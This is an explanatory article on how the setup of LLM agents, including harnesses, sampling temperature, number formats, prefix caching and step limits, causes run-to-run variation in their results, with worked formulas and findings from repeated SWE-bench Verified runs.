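# How the initial setup and orchestration of LLM agents affect their results

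## What an LLM agent is, and what is fixed before it starts

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. The model's output can be a request to run a command, search the web or edit a file. Other software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as new input. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way, as do many customer-support and research assistants.

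Before an agent starts work, the people who build it make many decisions, including which model to use, what instructions and tools to give it, and how to set up the machine it runs on. Anyone who compares agents or relies on one needs to know how much the results depend on these decisions, and how much the results vary when the decisions stay the same.

### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

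Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A model's vocabulary typically contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, the software picks one token and appends it to the text, and the calculation starts again. The text used in each calculation is called the context. It contains the instructions, the earlier conversation, any tool results and the model's output so far. Its maximum length is the context window.

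Temperature is the setting for how randomly the software picks. If token i has raw score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works this through for a toy customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. The tokens' raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 in every row below.

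| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

At temperature 1, this agent would look up the order in about 64 of 100 attempts and escalate the case in about 20, given the same customer message each time. Lower temperatures concentrate the probability on the top-scoring token. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software instead always takes the most likely token. This removes the random draw, but rounding in the model's arithmetic can still produce different output from the same input. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing, keeping either a fixed number of the most likely ones (top-k) or just enough of them to reach a chosen total probability (top-p).

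### The agent loop and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex takes the user's request, adds instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the combined text to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a directory. If the model returns a tool call, Codex executes it, appends the output to the text it sent before, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

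In the notation of Hydari and Iqbal, the agent has a state S, made up of the goal, the conversation, any retrieved material, the tools and the condition of the outside world. From S the model generates an output Y. Software parses Y into an action A, the environment returns an observation O, and all of it goes into the next state:

S → Y → A → O → next S

Random token draws occur only between S and Y. But O depends on A, and the next state contains O, so what happens in one round becomes part of the input to later rounds.

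The software around the model is the harness, or in many papers the scaffold. It builds the context, runs the tools, handles errors and decides when to stop. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, reduce the idea to an equation: agentic LLM = LLM + harness. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide the harness into six parts, which cover observation, context, control, action, state and verification. On their account the model does not by itself determine which observations come back, which actions are possible, where long-term notes live or how the system recovers from a failure. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* accordingly treats any test of an agent as a test of the harness and the model working together. (An evaluation harness is something else: it hands out the tasks, records the attempts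 and grades them.)

The simplest setup is a single model in a single loop. Larger systems divide the work among several steps, roles or agents, and a system's orchestration is how these are ordered and connected.

### One repair task, step by step

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from popular Python projects. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) uses one of the benchmark's tasks as an example. It concerns Django, a framework for building websites, which has a Paginator class that splits a long list into pages. The task is to let programmers loop over a Paginator directly to get its pages one after another. The agent has to find the right file and add a short method in the right place. A solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking others.

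Before the model produces its first token, people set the agent's configuration: the model version, prompts, tools, harness, sampling settings, starting state and computing environment. Bjarnason and colleagues, for example, ran the model Qwen3-32B at sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 0.

The context usually begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that precede the user's request. A sample configuration file from CooperBench, software for running coding agents alone or in teams, has a system prompt that requires exactly one command per reply. The agent therefore needs two rounds of the loop to search for a file and read it, while a more permissive prompt could allow both in one round.

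The tool descriptions come next. Codex gives the model a shell tool, which runs commands on the computer, with a one-line description and a list of its parameters, such as the working directory and a time limit. Codex also inserts a message about which folders the agent may write to and another naming the current directory. People wrote all of these texts and could have written them differently.

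Now the loop starts. The model's first output might be a search for "class Paginator" in the folder that holds Django's core code. The harness must recognise this as a command, which involves another prior choice: the evaluation toolkit EvalScope accepts either a structured tool call or, for models that lack that feature, a command set off inside ordinary text. The harness runs the search and appends the matching lines to the context. In later rounds the model requests the contents of the file, then an edit, then a run of the tests. If a test fails, the error message enters the context and the model can produce a second edit. The attempt normally ends when the model returns a closing message. The full sequence of model outputs and tool results is the trajectory, and one complete attempt is a run. (Where authors compare benchmark scores, "run" usually means one pass over all the tasks.)

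An attempt can also end because it reaches a preset limit. Bjarnason and colleagues allowed up to 500 tool calls in one harness and 100 in another. EvalScope defaults to 250 steps and 60 seconds per command, and the CooperBench file sets a limit of 100 steps and a cap on cost. An agent that needed 120 steps for the Paginator repair would fail under a limit of 100 but could succeed under the higher limits.

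Agents differ in how they keep the history of a long attempt. Both harnesses used by Bjarnason and colleagues only append to the context, so an early search result stays available word for word. However, the history keeps growing towards the context limit, which they set at 65,536 tokens for Qwen3-32B. Once the token count passes a threshold, Codex instead replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far. This list may omit details such as a line number from round three.

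The last choice made before the agent starts, and one that is easy to overlook, is how much computing power, memory and time it gets. The agent's commands run in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a machine's resources. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* explains that container software has separate settings for the resources it guarantees and the limit at which it kills the container. If an operator sets both to the same value, a momentary spike in memory use, such as while tests are running, can end an attempt that was about to succeed. A time limit can do the same. Resources can affect an agent's score, unlike in an ordinary question-and-answer test, because the agent installs packages and runs programs as part of solving the problem. Two agents with different resources are therefore in effect taking different tests.

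### Three kinds of difference

If a team runs the Paginator task twice and gets one pass and one failure, what the team can conclude depends on how the two attempts differed.

If the configuration was identical, the gap is run-to-run variation. Researchers can study it by running the same task with the same configuration many times and recording how the results spread. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats this variation as part of consistency. Besides success and failure, the paper compares which actions the attempts took, in what order, and how much time and money each one used.

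Rewording a task, or returning the same database fields in a different order, changes the presentation but not the content. Rabanser and colleagues give "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as an example. They classify this under robustness and test it with a separate protocol, in which the agent repeats the whole set of tasks with altered wording.

One attempt per wording cannot isolate the effect of a presentation change. If the wording has no effect and the agent solves the task with probability 0.6 either way, two single attempts will still disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures sensitivity to prompt changes, has this limitation. It divides the variation in scores into item difficulty, prompt effect and run-to-run variability. With only one run for each combination of item and prompt, the estimated prompt effect includes any run-to-run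 variability and is therefore an upper bound. A better experiment repeats each of several equivalent wordings and compares the averages. It needs more than two wordings because any single pair may be unusually close or unusually far apart.

A design change alters the system itself, such as by adding a tool for running tests, raising the step limit or splitting the work between two agents. To test its effect, the team changes one part of the configuration, keeps the rest constant, and compares repeated attempts on the same tasks with and without the change.

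A change in wording should also be judged differently from a change in design. A user has no reason to expect "end my plan" to work less well than "cancel my subscription", so a consistent gap between them counts against the agent. A tool for running tests gives the model new information, so a change in results is expected. The useful questions about a design change are whether it helps, on which tasks, and what drawbacks it has. It can also change what the test rewards. Anthropic's engineers point out that tight memory limits favour agents that write lean code, while generous ones favour agents that make good use of heavy software packages. Both abilities are reasonable to measure, as long as the limits are published with the score.

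It can be hard to tell a change in presentation from a change in design. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a workable rule: two prompts count as variants of each other only if they have the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. An instruction to reason step by step before answering changes the level of reasoning, so adding it is a design change even though it may be only a few words long.

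In Messing's framework, running more attempts or using more equivalent wordings reduces the error that variation between them adds to an average score. But running more attempts with one design doesn't show what another design would have scored. The effect of the design needs a separate figure next to the score, called a sensitivity. It measures how far the outcome moves, on average over runs, when one element of the configuration changes.

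The framework is less helpful for harnesses. Messing counts different harnesses as prompt variants, because a harness sets the system prompt, the tools and the loop. That may be good enough for estimating a realistic margin of error for a benchmark score, but it is too coarse for finding out why two scores differ, since it puts swapping in a synonym and adding a new tool in the same category.

### Scoring repeated attempts

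All these experiments produce several attempts per task, which can be scored in more than one way. The usual score, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

Bjarnason and colleagues set out how to estimate them. Suppose an agent has made m attempts at a task and c of them succeeded. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. For any k up to m, the estimates for that task are:

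```
pass@1 = c / m
pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)
```

The benchmark's figure is the average of these values over all its tasks.

If an agent solves a task in 6 of 10 attempts, its pass@1 is 0.6. The ten attempts form C(10, 2) = 45 pairs. The four failures form 6 of these pairs, so pass@2, the share of pairs with at least one success, is 1 − 6/45 ≈ 0.87. The six successes form 15 pairs, so pass^2, the share of pairs with two successes, is 15/45 ≈ 0.33.

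If the attempts are independent, counting pairs avoids the bias introduced by squaring 0.6 to get 0.36. Squaring is correct when the true success rate is known, but 0.6 is only an estimate from ten attempts, and the square of an estimate is slightly too high on average.

Anthropic recommends pass@k when one good solution is enough, and pass^k for customer-facing agents, because customers expect the service to work every time. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

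The two measures can also distinguish agents that have the same pass@1. Rabanser and colleagues note that average accuracy does not distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. For example, an agent that always solves half of a benchmark's tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 0.5, as does an agent that solves every task with probability one half. The first agent's pass@2 and pass^2 are also 0.5, while the second has a pass@2 of 0.75 and a pass^2 of 0.25. Retrying therefore helps only with the second agent.

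## Why small differences arise and grow

Identical requests often produce different text even at temperature 0, where no token is drawn at random. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

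Small differences hardly matter in a short biography, but they can matter a great deal for an agent because each action depends on the text that came before it.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Language models mostly run in 16-bit formats, such as BF16, which keeps 7 binary digits of the fraction, and FP16, which keeps 10. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart.

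With gaps this wide, the order in which a computer adds three numbers can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

```
(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1  =  0.0043 + 1  →  1.0078
(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027  →  1 + 0.0027  →  1
```

The exact total, 1.0043, is slightly closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so adding the small numbers first makes the result round up. If the 1 is added earlier, each small number is lost to rounding separately. In FP32 both orders give the same result.

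A model computes each raw score by adding up thousands of products, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides this work among many small processors. Thinking Machines notes that a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets the same result every time, down to the last bit. It therefore considers the common explanation for varying output, that these processors finish in a random order, to be incomplete.

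Their explanation is that the division of labour changes with the load on the server. A server collects requests from several users into a batch and processes them together. In a large batch there are enough separate sums to keep every processor busy. In a small batch the software may split one long sum among several processors and then add the parts, which changes the order of addition. Users can't see or control the size of the batch that their request lands in. (Software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size removes this source of variation, at some cost in speed.)

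These rounding differences usually have no effect on the text, because the most likely token is well ahead. Suppose the top two tokens have raw scores z₁ and z₂, and a different order of addition shifts the scores by e₁ and e₂. The second token overtakes the first only if

e₂ − e₁ > z₁ − z₂

The most probable word's lead over the runner-up therefore matters as much as the size of the rounding error. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which answers to the same question diverged between two setups. On one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a difference of 0.125 in raw score, which is the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the scores lay in that range, a single rounding step turned a lead of about six percentage points into a near-tie.

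### Hardware and number formats

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects benchmark scores. They ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 setups, varying the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across these setups, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
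|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The paper's headline standard deviation of 9.15 points comes from AIME'24, which has only 30 problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the standard deviation amounts to fewer than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model varied by about one point.

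The text varied much more than the scores did. In BF16, more than 90% of this model's MATH500 answers differed in at least one place between setups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The two DeepSeek models, which write out long chains of reasoning, also varied in answer length. On AIME'24, the average standard deviation in length was more than 9,000 tokens in BF16. A longer answer has more places where two tokens can nearly tie, and more text after the first difference.

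Changing only the number format can change a model's output. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16 on the same hardware at temperature 0. Repeated runs within one format matched exactly, but between formats 49% to 100% of answers differed, depending on the model and benchmark. For the small model TinyLlama, 59 of 100 answers to school mathematics problems differed. In 30 of these, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the point where the answers diverged. In a matched set of answers that agreed, the top token's median lead over the second was 5.9. According to Du and colleagues, the same model may run in BF16 on one machine and in FP16 on another because of library defaults or an operator's choice. Successive requests from one agent could therefore go to machines that can give different answers to the same prompt.

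### Cached prefixes

Prefix caching is another source of rounding differences, and agents are particularly exposed to it. An agent resends its whole context in every round, so most of the text is the same as in the round before. Servers save work by storing the intermediate results for text they have already processed and reusing them when a new request begins with the same text. Most serving software enables this by default.

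Reused results can differ slightly from recomputed ones because the order in which numbers are added can change. A model processes new tokens one at a time as it writes text, but a server that recomputes the text from scratch processes many tokens together.

In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) measured how prefix caching affects agents. Models ran at temperature 0 on 80 tasks that involved calling tools over several turns of conversation. The server handled one request at a time, so batch size could not vary. With caching off, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability, in all ten combinations of model, number format and serving software. With caching on, many runs took a different course from the uncached run.

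The share of runs that caching changed depended on the precision of the model's weights, which operators often compress from 16 bits to 8, 4 or 3 to save memory. For Qwen2.5-7B on the serving program llama.cpp, averaged over ten orders of the tasks, caching changed 37.4% of runs at 16 bits, 59.5% at 8 bits, 82.5% at 4 bits and 77.1% at 3 bits. On another serving program, vLLM, caching changed 62.5% of the same model's runs at 16 bits.

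The next table uses the recorded scores to show where the changes happened in one pass through the 80 tasks at 4 bits. It groups the model's token choices by how far the top token led in the uncached run.

| Lead in raw score | Points in the text | Points where caching changed the token |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.01 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | 33 | 14 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90 | 22 |
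| 0.3 to 1 | 246 | 20 |
| 1 to 3 | 629 | 4 |
| above 3 | 8,038 | 0 |

Nearly nine in ten choices had a lead above 3, and caching changed none of them. All the changes were among the small minority of closer choices, but they altered 65 of the 80 runs.

Near-ties were about equally common at 16 and 4 bits, so lower certainty does not explain why compressed models diverge more. Caching had a larger effect at 4 bits, where it changed the top token's lead by a median of 0.16, compared with 0.028 at 16 bits. Patodiya then converted the 4-bit weights into a 16-bit file, which kept their values almost unchanged but let the server use its 16-bit arithmetic. The share of changed runs fell from 81.9% to 33.4%. The extra divergence therefore came mainly from the way llama.cpp calculates with compressed weights, and other serving software may behave differently.

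Caching also makes a result depend on what the server did earlier. llama.cpp has an additional cache that stores whole conversations. When Patodiya repeated the tasks on the same server, 31 of 80 runs changed with this cache on, compared with one when it was off. The variation disappeared when Patodiya restored the cache to a known state before each attempt, so the server was deterministic, but its output depended on data left in the cache, which users neither send nor see. Two attempts with the same model, prompts, tools and settings can therefore start from different states, and the resulting variation may look like randomness in the model.

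These findings don't show that caching makes answers worse. In 1,300 comparisons on school mathematics problems, caching turned 13 wrong answers right and 7 right answers wrong, a net change in accuracy of +0.46 percentage points (95% interval −0.15 to +1.15). *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result from vLLM, where caching changed the text of 34% to 47% of answers but had little effect on average accuracy. Whether caching affects agents' success is still unknown, because the models in Patodiya's tests solved between 1% and 19% of the tool-use tasks, too few to show a difference. Those models were also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and ran on a single consumer GPU.

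### How one token changes a whole run

Once two runs differ by a token, the model predicts every later token from a different context in each run, so the runs can keep diverging without any further rounding errors.

For example, a customer-support agent might be handling a complaint about a missing parcel. The model is about to name a tool, and it gives "order" and "shipment" almost equal probability.

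1. In one run the model writes "order" and in the other "shipment". The contexts differ by one token.
2. The harness runs a different tool in each case. One returns the customer's payment record, and the other returns a tracking log that ends in "delivered". The contexts now differ by hundreds of tokens.
3. With the payment record in its context, the model issues a refund. With the tracking log, it asks the customer to check with the neighbours.
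4. The refund changes the company's accounts. From here on the two runs differ in the outside world as well as in their text.

A chatbot that only writes text can reach step 1 but not steps 2 to 4. Bjarnason and colleagues recorded two runs of the Django repair task that diverged in a similar way. In multi-agent systems, such a difference can spread when one agent's output becomes part of another's context.

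A simple calculation shows how small risks add up. Suppose that at each step there is a probability p that two runs make different choices with real consequences. The probability that this happens at least once in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an event has an independent 2% chance of occurring at each step (p = 0.02), the chance that it occurs at least once in a 50-step run (n = 50) is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%. The chance is 18% over 10 steps and 87% over 100.

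The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk and that the steps are independent, but the risk varies between real tasks. If half of all tasks had a risk of 4% per step and the other half had none, the average would still be 2%, but only 44% of the runs would diverge within 50 steps. Variation between tasks always lowers the share of runs that diverge, so 64% is somewhat high for an average risk of 2%.

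Patodiya's figures allow a rough check of the formula. At 16 bits, caching changed 3.5% of single answers to mathematics problems. The agent runs had about ten requests each, so the formula predicts that caching would change 30% of them, not far from the measured 37.4%. At 4 bits, caching changed about 45% of single answers, and the formula predicts that nearly every run would change, but 82.5% did. Mathematics answers and tool calls are different kinds of text, so neither comparison is exact, but the second suggests that some runs are much more stable than others.

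A different run can still reach the same result. Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write short programs in two number formats, BF16 and FP16. Only 26.2% of the programs were identical, but 97.6% had the same outcome when tested. On mathematics problems, however, changing the format altered whether the final answer was correct in 19% of cases. The 64% calculated above is therefore the chance of a consequential difference somewhere along the way, not the chance of failure.

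### Rewording as a shift in the input

Rewording a prompt creates a larger initial difference than a rounding error because it visibly changes the model's input. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) uses the Taylor expansion, a standard tool of calculus, to describe the effect of that change.

Inside a model, each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Let h₀ be the hidden state for one wording and h₁ for another with the same meaning, and let π be the probability of a particular next token. If h₁ is close to h₀, the change in the logarithm of that probability is approximately the slope at h₀ multiplied by the distance moved:

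log π(h₁) − log π(h₀) ≈ ∇log π(h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient ∇log π says how steeply the log probability changes in each direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product can't be larger than the length of the gradient times the length of the shift:

|change in log π| ≤ ‖∇log π(h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

For example, with a gradient of length 0.1 and a shift of length 2, the log probability can change by at most 0.2. A token with a probability of 40% could then rise to 49% or fall to 33%. If another token had a probability of 45%, the rise might be enough to change the model's choice.

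Liu and Chu computed both factors for 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates with the same meaning. For comparison, they examined an image classifier, where most layers brought the representations of similar images closer together. In Llama3.2-3B, the hidden states of equivalent prompts instead moved apart, from a distance of almost zero to about 70 over the layers, and the upper limit on the change grew with that distance. Forcing the two hidden states to coincide at a chosen layer made the model less sensitive to wording, which supports the view that the distance partly causes this sensitivity.

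Typing errors moved the hidden state further than stray spaces or punctuation did, and replacing words with synonyms moved it least. Liu and Chu attribute this to tokenisation. A misspelled word often breaks into different tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged.

The mathematics is weaker than the experiments, however. The inequality gives only an upper bound, so the actual change may be small even when the bound is large. The approximation holds only for small shifts, and a distance of 70 may be too large. The analysis also covers only a single next token, as Liu and Chu acknowledge. It can help explain why two wordings lead to different first actions, but not what happens to an agent over the following 50 steps.

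### Is it chaos?

Several researchers have turned to chaos theory to describe those later steps. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, two almost identical starting states drift apart exponentially while both stay within a limited range. If d(0) is the initial distance between the two states and d(t) the distance after t steps, then for a while

d(t) ≈ d(0) × e^(λt)

The rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Its strict definition takes a vanishingly small initial difference and follows it for an unlimited time:

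λ = lim (t → ∞) lim (d(0) → 0) of (1/t) × ln(d(t)/d(0))

A negative λ means that small differences shrink, and a positive λ means that they grow. With λ = 0.1 per step, a difference doubles about every seven steps. If language models behaved like this, one could measure λ once and calculate how long two runs would stay similar.

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) tried to do so with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at temperature 0. They added a random disturbance, too small to correspond to any change in the words, to the numerical form of a prompt and compared the model's hidden states with those of an undisturbed run.

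In about 90% of the pairs, the two runs produced the same tokens at first, and the distance between them jumped to near its maximum when they chose different tokens. Before that point, the disturbance affected only the model's internal values, and the distance could even shrink, which gives a negative exponent. An exponential curve fitted the data poorly, and the researchers concluded that they could not estimate a global exponent robustly. They propose counting the tokens until the first difference instead.

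They also limited the window of text the model could use. When the window held only the current token, the disturbance could not spread and the runs never diverged. With a very short window, they diverged almost at once. With a medium window, many pairs never diverged, because the disturbed prompt left the window before any token had changed, and from then on the text in the window was identical in both runs. With a long window, the disturbance stayed in the window and the runs eventually diverged.

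*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) examines even smaller disturbances, within a single pass through the model. The smallest were lost in rounding and left the result identical to the last bit. Somewhat larger ones either disappeared or set off a cascade of rounding errors, with no clear relation between the size of the disturbance and the size of the effect. Above that range, the change in the input affected the result more than the rounding errors did. Near an artificially created tie between two tokens, the top token changed erratically and differed between about 16% of neighbouring test points. Such ties are rare, though, and in the paper's tests on ordinary prompts, the top token's lead barely changed.

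*Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng et al., 2025) goes furthest, concluding that language models are chaotic systems. Its "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" describes how differences develop from one layer to the next. But a model has a fixed number of layers, 40 in the one studied, so growth across layers can't satisfy a definition of chaos that requires unlimited time. The exponent also doesn't show how differences develop over the steps of an agent's run.

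"Sensitive at near-ties" describes language models better than "chaotic" does, judging by the measurements. As in a chaotic system, a minute cause can lead to a completely different result. But almost any small difference in a chaotic system eventually grows, whereas many in a language model disappear for good. The definition of λ also requires differences that can be arbitrarily small, while two texts that differ at all differ by at least one token. As long as the tokens match, the text carries no trace of the disturbance. A few close decisions account for most of the divergence, and a record of the top token's lead would show where they are. These measurements of near-ties and hidden states come from models with 20 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unknown whether the largest current models follow the same pattern.

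### The harness as a controller

All these accounts describe how differences arise and spread, but agents also receive feedback that can bring a run back on course. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, has a standard way to describe this. A controller measures the state of a system, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the gap. In an agent, the harness can play this role:

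```
x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))
y(t)   = g(x(t))
u(t)   = k(y(t))
```

Here x is the state of the run, meaning the context and the outside world. The disturbance w is anything that pushes the run off course, such as a flipped token or an unlucky random draw. The measurement y is what the harness can check, such as a test result or an error message. The rule k determines the harness's response u, such as adding the error message to the context, retrying or stopping. The function f includes the model. Guo and colleagues' list of the parts of a harness, which includes observation, control and verification, fits this scheme well.

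The earlier calculation can be extended to include correction. Suppose a run that is on course goes off course with probability p at each step, and a run that is off course returns with probability r. If these probabilities stay constant, the chance of being off course after n steps is

p / (p + r) × (1 − (1 − p − r)ⁿ)

With p = 0.02 and n = 50, the result depends heavily on r:

| Chance of correction per step | Chance of being off course after 50 steps |
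|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.02 | 44% |
| 0.05 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 9% |

These numbers are hypothetical, but they illustrate how an agent can make frequent small deviations and still reach the right result most of the time. The corrected runs would still produce different text, and might take different amounts of time and money.

A controller can fix a problem only if it can detect the problem and undo the damage. A coding agent with a good set of tests can find out that its edit was wrong, while an agent writing a market report may never receive such a signal. A harness can restore a file, but it can't recall an email that a customer has already read. Feedback can also do harm, since a faulty test can lead an agent to change a correct solution.

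The harness also has thresholds, such as the token count at which Codex shortens the history. If two runs differ by a few tokens, one can stay below that threshold and keep the full error message in its context, while the other crosses it and continues with a summary that may leave the message out. Similarly, a flipped token that adds one step to a run can make the agent hit its step limit just before it finishes.

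## Experiments that repeat a run without changing anything

Bjarnason and colleagues measured run-to-run variation on a large scale with SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task benchmark that contains the Django repair. They tested three models: Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding agents; and Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in two harnesses, nano-agent and R2E-Gym. Nano-agent is their own minimal design. R2E-Gym has more features, and the developers of DeepSWE-preview used it to train that model.

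Every combination ran at the temperature the model's developers recommend and again at temperature 0. Each of the 12 configurations ran ten times on the 500 tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories in total. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved, followed by the standard deviation across the ten runs.

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
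| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten identical runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the configuration. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0.6 scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. Scores varied both on the researchers' own GPUs, which ran the two Qwen-based models, and on Mistral's hosted service, which ran Devstral-2, so a fault in one server setup can't explain the variation.

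The gap between the best and worst scores tends to widen as researchers add runs, so the standard deviation is a better basis for comparison. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent will differ by 2 points or more about 35% of the time. Many papers run each agent once and report improvements of this size.

### From the benchmark score to the single task

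A standard deviation of 1.5 points may seem small, but averaging over 500 tasks hides most of the variation. Suppose that the outcomes of different tasks are independent and that the agent solves task i with probability p_i. For a benchmark of N tasks, the variance of the score is then

SD² = (1/N) × average of p_i(1 − p_i)

Two attempts at task i disagree with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i). Averaged over all tasks, the chance that two attempts disagree is therefore

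2 × N × SD²

For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, this gives 2 × 500 × 0.015² = 22.5%. If the agent attempted the whole benchmark twice, the outcome would change on more than a fifth of the tasks, but most of the gains and losses would cancel out in the total. (The 22.5% is a rough figure, since a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is itself uncertain by about a quarter.)

The same agent solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5), so it had mixed results on 37.4% of tasks. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the figures were 76.2% and 49.1%, which leaves 27.1% of tasks with mixed results.

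The variation is also concentrated in some tasks. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance on every task, it would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and fewer than 1% all five times. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time, so many tasks are either easy for the agent or too hard for it.

A high average score limits how much the total can vary between runs. An agent that averages 95% on 500 independent tasks can't have a standard deviation above about one percentage point. Stronger models will therefore look steadier on a benchmark they have nearly solved, but may vary just as much on harder work.

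### Where two runs part

Bjarnason and colleagues also measured first-token divergence, the position of the first token at which two trajectories for the same task differ. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median was the fifth token after the shared prompts at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B in the same harness, it was the ninth token at temperature 1.0 and the 32nd at temperature 0. Even at temperature 0, pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory.

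For example, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens in two attempts at the Django repair, both run in nano-agent at temperature 0. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

The first run then searched a single file, whose path the model had assumed, while the second searched the whole directory of core code. Both found the right file, but the first run inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the Python syntax, and it failed. The second run examined the surrounding code more closely, put the method in the right place and passed.

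Bjarnason and colleagues treat the difference at token 94 as the start of a cascade that led to opposite outcomes. The order of events fits that explanation, but two runs can't show that this token decided the result, because any of the thousands of later choices could have decided it instead. A stronger test would restart the agent many times from each version of token 94 and compare the success rates.

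Early divergence also isn't enough to predict that two runs will have different outcomes. Nearly all pairs of runs diverge early, but on 63% of the tasks DeepSWE-preview either succeeded in all five attempts or failed in all five. Most differences in the first few tokens are probably harmless, as the choice between "search" and "check" appears to be. The researchers expect variation to grow with the length of the task, but they did not compare short tasks with long ones.

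### What temperature 0 changes

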